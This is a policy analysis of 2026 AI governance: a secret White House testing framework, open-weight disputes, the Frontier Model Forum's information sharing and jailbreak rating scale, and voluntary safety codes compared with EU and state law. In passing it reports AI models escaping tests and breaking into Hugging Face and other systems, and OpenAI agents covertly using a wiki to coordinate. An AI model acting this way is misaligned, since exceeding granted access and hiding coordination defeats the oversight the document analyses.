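The administration finished the framework for voluntary testing by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to a group that included those three companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller ones. The administration did not plan to publish it. McGuire called this "baffling" in a post quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

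People briefed on the contents told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out many companies with less advanced systems. During the review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. Limiting access could burden developers that use new models in their own work before release.

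Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller and open-source laboratories had several objections. Most of them had not seen the rules. Some open-weight companies did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. They also feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to be "government-approved".

That fear is reasonable, because a bank choosing between two models might well pick the one that security officials had examined, even if the other was just as safe. But the exemption also spares open-weight developers a wait of up to 30 days, so it could help or hurt them overall. Publishing the definitions and letting any developer volunteer a model for examination would address most of the complaints without revealing the classified tests.

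The three companies that commented on the draft do not seem to have got everything they wanted from the framework. Amodei had asked for tests of both open and closed models, but this version puts the burden on closed ones. That may change, as Mitchell reported that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

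The order's voluntary status may also mean little in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had created an involuntary licensing system, citing the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that has seen a competitor lose two models overnight has a strong reason to take part.

### Limits before release or wide access

Companies on both sides say they want safe AI, but they define safety differently. Amodei considers a model safe to release if tests find that it does not give users dangerous abilities, or that its safeguards hold. Nvidia and its allies believe safety comes from giving many defenders capable models and letting outsiders examine how those models behave.

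The disagreement depends largely on whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, which may vary by field. In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it and distribute the repair, sometimes within days. Defenders could be much worse off in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's main example of what defenders need came from cybersecurity, so its argument does not easily extend to biological weapons.

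The signatories also compared open weights with open-source software, where outside scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison holds only in part, because programmers can find errors by reading source code, while researchers mostly have to experiment with a model to discover its dangerous behaviour.

Testing before release has a weakness too, which the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. The damage happened during a test, and one of the models involved was not yet public, so a rule about releases would not have prevented it. Better containment inside OpenAI might have. Anthropic also reported three similar break-ins, and Meta disclosed one in August, caused by an outside contractor's error in setting up a test.

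The response to the intrusion is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that everyone needs one. Closed-model developers could give vetted security teams versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic already does something like this through Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme in advance, it would have avoided the refusals, but the attack data would still have left its machines.

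Both sides support testing models. The letter's signatories called for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and Amodei accepts open weights for models that pass. They disagree about what should happen when tests show that a model is dangerous. Amodei wants the government to be able to stop the release, while the signatories asked it to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harm. Waiting for demonstrated harm would be too late for a model that could help cause a pandemic.

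### How much does commercial interest explain?

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia fits this pattern well because every additional model creates demand for its chips. Anthropic also fits, because cheap open-weight models could reduce its profit margins as it prepares to go public, and all three measures Amodei proposed would slow or burden its competitors.

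Other parts of Anthropic's position are harder to explain if the company wanted only to burden its rivals. Amodei rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, although he acknowledged that it would protect US developers from competition. He also welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, though Anthropic's closest open-weight competitors would still face the tests. Amodei held much the same views for years before Kimi K3 appeared, so he did not adopt them in response to it.

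The record of the largest companies is more mixed than a simple split between open and closed would predict.

| Company | Support for testing | Signed the letter? | In the alliance at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants mandatory tests and a power to block releases | No | No |
| OpenAI | Proposed international certification | Yes, after publication | No |
| Google | DeepMind's head proposed an industry-funded testing body | Yes, after publication | No |
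| Microsoft | Signed a federal testing agreement; praised Hassabis's plan | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | xAI signed a testing agreement; Elon Musk praised Hassabis's plan | Yes, after publication | Yes |
| Meta | Accepted the voluntary federal framework | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Accepted the voluntary federal framework | Yes | Yes, as its organiser |

OpenAI and Google signed even though they sell mostly closed models. Signing can still fit their commercial interests, because it had almost no downside and Anthropic had drawn considerable criticism for refusing. Neither company joined the alliance, which would have meant helping to promote open alternatives to their own products, so their actions match their commercial interests more closely than their signatures do.

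Microsoft supported federal tests and, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, also helped to organise the letter. There is little contradiction between the two, because nothing in the letter rules out testing. Supporting both also suits a company that develops models and rents out computing power for other people's models. But Microsoft has so many interests that almost any position would have served one of them, so its case does little to confirm the commercial explanation.

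Amazon's motives are harder to judge. Its chief executive raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with the Treasury Secretary shortly before the export controls, according to The Next Web. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic, so it had a reason to want those models to stay on the market. But it also develops competing models, so its concerns may have reflected genuine alarm, rivalry or both.

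The incidents may have changed companies' minds, but the timing suggests that the intrusion at Hugging Face did not. The trade association requested a formal process in June, and all three chief executives had set out their proposals before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the intrusion on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved "a point we've long believed", that no company working in secret would solve AI safety. Nvidia used the same incident to support a policy that already suited it.

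Employees may have been easier to persuade. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers asked the government to help create tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Anthropic joined them. Many of these employees would probably earn less if their companies slowed down, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for their request. But the timing alone is not enough to establish that the intrusion prompted it.

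The June interventions are more likely to have changed what companies asked for. The executives who spoke to Politico said they wanted formal rules because of the improvised controls. Some of them worked in an industry that had donated heavily to elect Trump on the promise that he would leave AI alone.

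## What does the Frontier Model Forum do, and what can it not do?

Companies that disagreed over open weights and federal testing in 2026 still work together on safety through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum writes guidance, funds research and passes confidential warnings between its members. It has no known power to make a member act on the guidance, research or warnings.

According to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023), the four companies announced the forum in July 2023, a week after President Biden met with them and three other AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards and discuss future regulation. The timing fits an attempt to forestall a law, but the companies may just have wanted to act on what they had discussed. Amazon and Meta later joined the four founders, and the forum had six members in June 2026.

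### Membership, money and lobbying

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy a frontier model. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore be about a year behind the leader and still qualify. xAI and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 would probably qualify on capability alone, but neither is a member.

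Applicants must also show a record of safety work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's membership page, they must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and publish guidelines for managing those risks. They must give evidence that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that they support outside evaluations. They must also take part in the forum's activities and help fund its work for at least three years.

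A company must do more to meet these conditions than to sign a pledge that is open to anyone. But applicants supply the evidence themselves, and the criteria don't mention an outside auditor or any checks after a company joins.

Member companies also run the forum. In the forum's *Our purpose*, the founders promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives. The forum's current account of its governance mentions only an operating board of member representatives. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names the six people on that board, at least four of whom had jobs in policy or public affairs. No outsider sits on the board, whereas Partnership on AI's board includes people from universities and foundations.

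The forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, about a tenth of BSA's. Between 55% and 61% of its spending went on programmes, and most of the rest went on administration. This revenue can support a small expert staff, but probably not regular inspections of six large developers.

When the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026, he cited the forum's policy against lobbying and said he would not advocate specific measures. But he also said that policymakers should strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

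Meserole described large-scale, unauthorised distillation of US models as a security threat, because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but stopping such copying would also protect members from cheaper competitors. His testimony did not back or oppose a bill, which is consistent with the forum's policy, but it was still advice from an industry-funded organisation.

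### Guidance and research grants

By September 2026 the forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Many explain how to write and apply a safety framework, a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the usual steps. A developer identifies the main risks, decides what level of capability would call for more protection, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm.

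Every member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but it is hard to say how much credit the forum deserves. The companies had also promised such frameworks in the Seoul commitments of 2024, and California law now requires them. The forum's guidance may have made the frameworks better or more alike without being the reason they exist.

A March 2025 Forum brief sorts information from biological safety tests into three groups: what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay inside the company. Keeping some details private is sensible, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. But unless an outsider checks the sorting, a developer could hide an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive.

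The forum's most tangible contribution is probably the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that pays for outside research. The four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with three philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The annual report does not separate the companies' money from the philanthropists'.

Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, or about $330,000 each on average. The second gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, or about $470,000 each. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the 11 were chosen from over 100 proposals, on subjects including biological risks, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents.

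One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research. The research organisation SecureBio developed the test and has made it available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could help with bacterial weapons. Unlike most of the forum's work, tests like these let people outside the companies produce their own evidence.

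The fund has become less independent of the companies, however. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described it as "administered independently" by Meridian, a separate organisation. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum has managed the fund directly since then. The forum, which is funded by six developers, now awards grants to researchers who may test those developers' models. Researchers who hope for another grant have a reason not to offend the companies, though this need not bias their results.

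### How members share information

In March 2025, the forum's members signed an agreement to share information. The forum had spent the previous year working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what rivals could share and what legal protection they needed. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, early trials included telling researchers at other companies about jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) that Anthropic had published, and about OpenAI's reports on security threats. The companies made this material public, so these examples are weak evidence that rivals will share secrets.

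The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples are a new jailbreak, or data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to change how a model behaves.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe a group that is trying to steal model weights and the methods it uses.
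- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

If a member of the Frontier Model Forum discovers a jailbreak that might also work on other companies' models, it can share the details through the forum, but only with other members. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use the information, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting threats and planning for incidents. A recipient could use the jailbreak to find and fix the same weakness in its own model, but not to gain a commercial advantage. The forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

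Sharing is voluntary, and the full agreement is not public. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that this made it impossible to tell whether or how the agreement would be enforced. Outsiders also cannot see what would happen to a company that used a rival's information for a forbidden purpose.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information. The material included security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum said this sharing had helped companies make their models safer. It also said it had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses.

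The update gives no examples of warnings and doesn't include how many warnings members sent or how many companies sent them. Some secrecy is necessary, because a public description of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. But the forum could publish totals, or the average time recipients took to fix a weakness, without revealing how any attack worked.

The agreement is also narrower than the forum's original mandate to share information among companies, governments and other interested groups. The forum planned in 2026 to try sharing with other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. Many developers already have their own voluntary channels with the US government, so officials do not depend entirely on the forum. Smaller developers and independent researchers have fewer alternatives.

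### Why confidential sharing can work

Sharing a warning is much cheaper than most safety measures, so free-riding is less of a problem. In the earlier example, a firm would not buy a safeguard that cost 10 because its own benefit was only 6. A warning might cost the sender 1 in staff time and bring it a benefit of 2, because an attack on a rival could damage the whole industry's reputation. The sender would then gain even if no other firm shared warnings in return.

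The group's small size also helps, because six companies can notice if one of them receives warnings for a year without sending any, and can then share less with it. The writer who raised doubts about the agreement also thought a private channel could let developers exchange safety research they would consider too commercially risky to publish.

However, a developer loses more by revealing that its own safeguards failed, or that an unreleased model has a new ability rivals have not matched, than by describing a hacker who attacks everyone. The agreement is therefore likely to work best for outside threats and least well for capabilities of concern, where early warning could matter most. Figures for each category would show whether this is happening.

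### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the forum argued that policymakers often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. The table applies the forum's distinctions to a hypothetical case in which an AI agent escapes from a test.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, often before any harm | After a defined event, usually by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
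| Participants | Developers, researchers and governments | A company and a public authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Limiting and repairing the damage |
| In the example | The developer tells rivals how the agent got out | The developer notifies the state | The developer cuts off the agent's access and replaces stolen passwords |

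The distinction is useful because a system designed for one purpose may do another badly. Companies will not speak freely to rivals if every conversation could lead to a fine, and a government office that receives reports may have nobody able to act on them. The forum recommended that governments build the capacity to respond at the same time as they create reporting requirements.

It also asked governments to define reportable incidents precisely, with help from the companies that would have to report them. Vague definitions could produce many trivial reports or lead companies to interpret the rules differently. BSA made a similar complaint about California's SB 53, and the legislature partly accepted it.

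The forum's advice on near misses is harder to accept. It said that developers should generally share less serious events and early warning signs through voluntary channels. But an agent that escapes from a test without doing damage may reveal the same weakness as one that breaks into a hospital's network. If developers share such events only with one another, the government may not learn about the weakness until someone is hurt. One way to avoid this would be to send a regulator a short confidential report, without treating every near miss as a violation.

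The forum also said that sharing information with other companies should not by itself trigger a duty to report. This makes sense as long as the law bases the duty on the incident itself. A company that had a serious incident would then have to report it whether or not it had told its rivals, so it would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

The forum also argued that companies cannot properly analyse the cause of an incident if they have to report it too soon. New York's 72-hour deadline may well be too short for a full investigation, but a company can usually report the incident within that time and send the analysis later.

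### The incidents of 2026

The forum had published advice on AI agents before the most serious incidents became public. A June 2026 brief described how security can fail in the model, the software around it, the environment where it runs or the tools it uses. Meserole told Congress that developers should give an agent only the access it needs, and that strict controls on its environment could limit the damage when something went wrong.

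The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that a company can help write good guidance and still fail to contain its own models. It does not prove that OpenAI ignored the forum's advice, because OpenAI's models escaped their test through a previously unknown flaw.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models, so half of the forum's members had such an incident. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of Congress had demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent more attacks. As of 10 September, the forum's list of publications contained nothing about the incidents. Its members may have discussed them in private, where technical details would be most useful, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

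In another case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before disclosing it, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). This behaviour seems to fall under the agreement's capabilities of concern, which include model autonomy. If OpenAI quickly warned the other members, they had time to look for similar behaviour in their own agents. But sharing is voluntary, so OpenAI may have complied with the agreement even if it did not warn them.

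The forum responded more visibly to the dispute that had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. After restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is, which it had been developing with its Project Glasswing partners. It wrote that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

By November the forum had released its own version, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared to CVSS, a common system for rating software flaws. As Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains, it combines four scores:

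- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks
- how easily an attacker can use it
- how easily an attacker can discover it

Anthropic's draft uses much the same factors. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak, the jailbreak that worried the government would score low on the first factor. A shared scale could therefore help a developer contest a government order, but it could also help officials explain why one is justified.

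Executives from five member companies praised the forum's jailbreak rating scale in the announcement. Meta was not quoted, though this may not be significant. The forum is taking public comments on the scale until 21 December 2026 and still has to test whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The announcement does not require developers to act when a jailbreak gets a high score.

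### What the forum can require of its members

The forum can refuse to admit a company, and it expects members to pay for at least three years. Its membership criteria, governance page and annual report do not mention any power to inspect a member, order it to change a practice, fine it or expel it. The forum has not announced any disciplinary action, though it may have put pressure on a member privately. All six companies that joined were still members in June 2026.

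| Subject | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check from the forum's publications |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Each member has published one | Whether the company follows it |
| Research grants | Recipients, subjects and the total for each round | How reviewers compared the proposals |
| Information sharing | The three categories and nine permitted uses | How often members share and what they fix as a result |
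| Discipline | No announced penalty and no known expulsion | Private complaints or pressure |

Critics can reasonably object that membership makes a company look responsible without making it behave responsibly. Barnett and King's conditions for a trustworthy programme include a credible check on members and consequences for those that perform badly. The forum's admission rules may keep out companies with no safety programme, but they provide neither once a company has joined. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a company keeps its other promises, including those it made to the White House.

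Independent tests also suggest that sharing has not made members' safeguards equally strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. FAR.AI had received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, but this evidently did not stop it from publishing results unfavourable to Google, a founding member.

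The difference remained in November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap might have been larger without the forum. But FAR.AI based its proposed minimum standard entirely on defences that developers already use, so weaker companies may need a stronger reason to adopt known defences more than they need new ones.

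A forum for sharing information can be useful without enforcement powers, and such powers might make members less willing to admit mistakes. Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to see enforcement as a job for another body. In September 2026 they were reportedly planning a separate standards authority (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

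## What do the voluntary codes commit companies to?

AI companies have made their most detailed safety promises in voluntary commitments and codes, mostly at governments' request. Six such texts appeared between 2023 and 2026. They cover similar subjects and differ mainly in whether a promise has a deadline, someone to check it and consequences for breaking it.

### Who wrote the codes and who signed

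The White House secured the first set of commitments in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists three rounds of signatures: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that July, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024.

The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could have released a model as powerful as GPT-4 without testing it under the commitments. The September commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own most powerful model. This brought in companies such as Cohere and IBM, whose models might never be the industry's most powerful, but it still left out a company's smaller models.

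The G7 governments published a code of conduct in October 2023, after talks they called the Hiroshima process. Companies don't sign the code, but since 2025 they have been able to take part by answering a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which publishes their answers.

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The copy in AGORA's database (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) lists 16 signatories from several regions, including Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), days before signatories' safety frameworks were due.

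Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies as signing all three chapters and xAI as signing only the one on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

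The newest text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A later list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI without explanation. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

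| Text | Authors | Companies taking part | Absent or unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Biden White House, in talks with companies | 16, including Google, Meta and OpenAI | xAI; Chinese developers |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 governments | No signatories; 20 organisations answered the OECD's first questionnaire | Any company that does not answer |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | UK and South Korean governments, probably in negotiation with companies | 20, including Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI | Apple, Alibaba and DeepSeek |
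| AI Industry Alliance commitments, 2024 | China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek | Companies outside China |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | 13 independent experts | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | Meta refused; no Chinese developers |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Participants in a meeting hosted by France | Nine or ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Google and Meta |

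### What companies promise

The White House list set the pattern for later texts. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outside experts red-team new models.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
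5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish each model's abilities, limits and test results.
7. Prioritise research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The eighth commitment places little burden on companies, since they have commercial reasons to build such systems anyway. The second committed each company to creating or joining a forum for developing shared safety standards, so the Frontier Model Forum was partly a way for its founders to keep a promise to the government.

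The Seoul text repeats all eight commitments almost word for word as "current best practices". The G7 code's eleven actions include many of the same measures and add protection for personal data and intellectual property. The AIIA commitments also include red-teaming and openness about what models can do.

The main addition at Seoul was the safety framework. Each company promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

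This limit is less firm than it sounds, because each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. The company should take advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and it may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. A company could therefore raise a threshold shortly before its next model would have crossed it, publish its reasons and still claim to have kept the commitment.

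The EU code makes this kind of change harder. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers still choose how much risk they will accept, but they must define measurable risk levels in advance. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that this makes it hard to adjust the levels to suit a planned launch. Developers must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest level that any of their models has reached, which gives the regulator some warning.

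The Paris Call's most notable promise is that developers will have mechanisms for stopping their models, including during training and internal use. This would cover a test like the one from which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Recent state laws on frontier AI contain no shutdown requirement, so the voluntary text goes further in this respect. But it covers only operations the developer controls, not copies that other people have downloaded. Open-weight developers such as Mistral could hardly have signed without that limit.

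Other parts of the Paris Call are much weaker. Developers promise to support outside evaluations, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer whose existing practice includes little outside testing could argue that it need not change anything. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds nothing in a country without such standards.

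### Deadlines, checks and penalties

| Text | Central promise | Deadline | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Test, protect and report on new leading models | Effective immediately, with no dates for separate steps | Nobody | No set penalty |
| G7 code | Manage risks through eleven actions | None for the actions | The OECD publishes answers but does not grade them | No set penalty |
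| Seoul | Publish a safety framework and stay within its thresholds | February 2025 for the framework | Mainly the company itself | No set penalty |
| AIIA | Red-team models and disclose their limits | None known | No known outside check | No known penalty |
| EU code | Assess and reduce severe risks before release | Several, from two days for the worst incidents to 12 months for reviews | The EU's AI Office | The company can no longer rely on the code to show compliance; the AI Act allows fines |
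| Paris Call | Disclose risks and be able to shut models down | None | No body named for the whole text | No set penalty |

Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth. Like the other five codes, it contains no shared limits on risk. Even under the EU code, two developers could test equally dangerous models and make different release decisions because they had defined acceptable risk differently. Shared limits would be difficult to write while tests remain unreliable, but without such limits a cautious developer has no assurance that its rivals will also hold back.

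The texts differ in how much evidence they provide. An OECD questionnaire at least puts companies' answers in a common format, so a researcher can compare them or ask why one company left something out. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare test results as well as descriptions of company policy. But the text gives no operator or opening date for the repository.

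### A vague clause and a precise one

In the seventh White House commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company could claim to have kept this promise if it doubled its safety staff but ignored their advice, or if it halved the team but gave the remaining staff power to delay a launch. A company that changed nothing could say that its team was already powerful enough.

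Wang and colleagues had to turn this commitment into yes-or-no questions to score it. They asked whether each company empowered its safety teams, advanced safety research, took steps on privacy and protected children. They gave credit only for evidence the company had published, but they had to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough. A more specific promise, such as letting the head of safety delay any launch and counting the delays each year, would have left less to their judgement.

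The EU code is more exact about when a company must finish its safety framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the company to confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

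Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 and plans to launch its model on 7 June. Four weeks after notification is 31 May and two weeks before launch is 24 May, so the developer must confirm the framework by 24 May to meet both deadlines. If it confirms the framework that day, the AI Office must have a copy by 31 May. If it waited until 25 May, it would break the promise unless it delayed the launch.

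The AI Office can check the dates, but the public can't unless the developer or the office discloses them. A framework can also arrive on time and still be poor. The code requires it to be "state-of-the-art", but experts may disagree about whether it is. The code partly addresses this by requiring an assessment at least every 12 months after launch, in which the company records each time it failed to follow the framework and why. An official who suspects a problem can ask for this assessment.

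The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are also short. Signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Whether OpenAI broke the code depends on when it learned of the intrusion, what it told officials privately, and whether the intrusion met the code's definition of a serious incident. An investigator could settle each of these points.

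The Seoul text is much looser about what governments should learn. Companies promise that, "as appropriate", they will give trusted bodies such as their home governments details they can't publish. A company could claim to have met this wording by sending its government a one-page summary. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that a thorough version could include the dates of a training run, the computing power it will use, a description of the data, the model's expected capabilities and the location of the computers.

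### The EU code and the AI Act

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which covered the Seoul commitments, reports Yoshua Bengio's argument that voluntary promises need to be backed by regulation. Bengio, an AI researcher, later co-led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter. The EU code has this backing because the AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the code.

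A developer that signs can show that it meets those duties by following the code. One that refuses must show this another way, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But Samwald and colleagues wrote into the code that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

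The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict access to the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). A developer with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

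The AI Office was quick to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models released before August 2025 need not comply until August 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

The Commission punishes breaches of the Act, not the code, but a signatory that misses a deadline in the code weakens its own evidence of compliance and gives officials a reason to look more closely. Meta avoided that risk by refusing to sign, but it still has the same legal duties and can't point to the code when the AI Office asks how it meets them.

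### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have turned the central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, into a legal duty. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, so the state doesn't have to show that a statement deceived a customer.

Both laws dropped their audit requirements but still require developers to disclose whether they used third-party evaluators, CSIS found. The financial risk is far smaller than in Europe. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million would be 0.01% of revenue, compared with up to 3% under the AI Act.

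The covered harms differ too. According to CSIS, current US state bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, depending on the bill. The EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, so a developer could fully follow its California framework and still need to do more in Europe.

New laws may weaken some older promises. The companies that made the White House commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but didn't specify whether a state or foreign law would count. If a company decided that California's SB 53 had replaced its commitments, it might also drop the ones that SB 53 doesn't cover, such as rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Future commitments could avoid this if each one expired only when a law covered its subject.

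### Consumer law and broken promises

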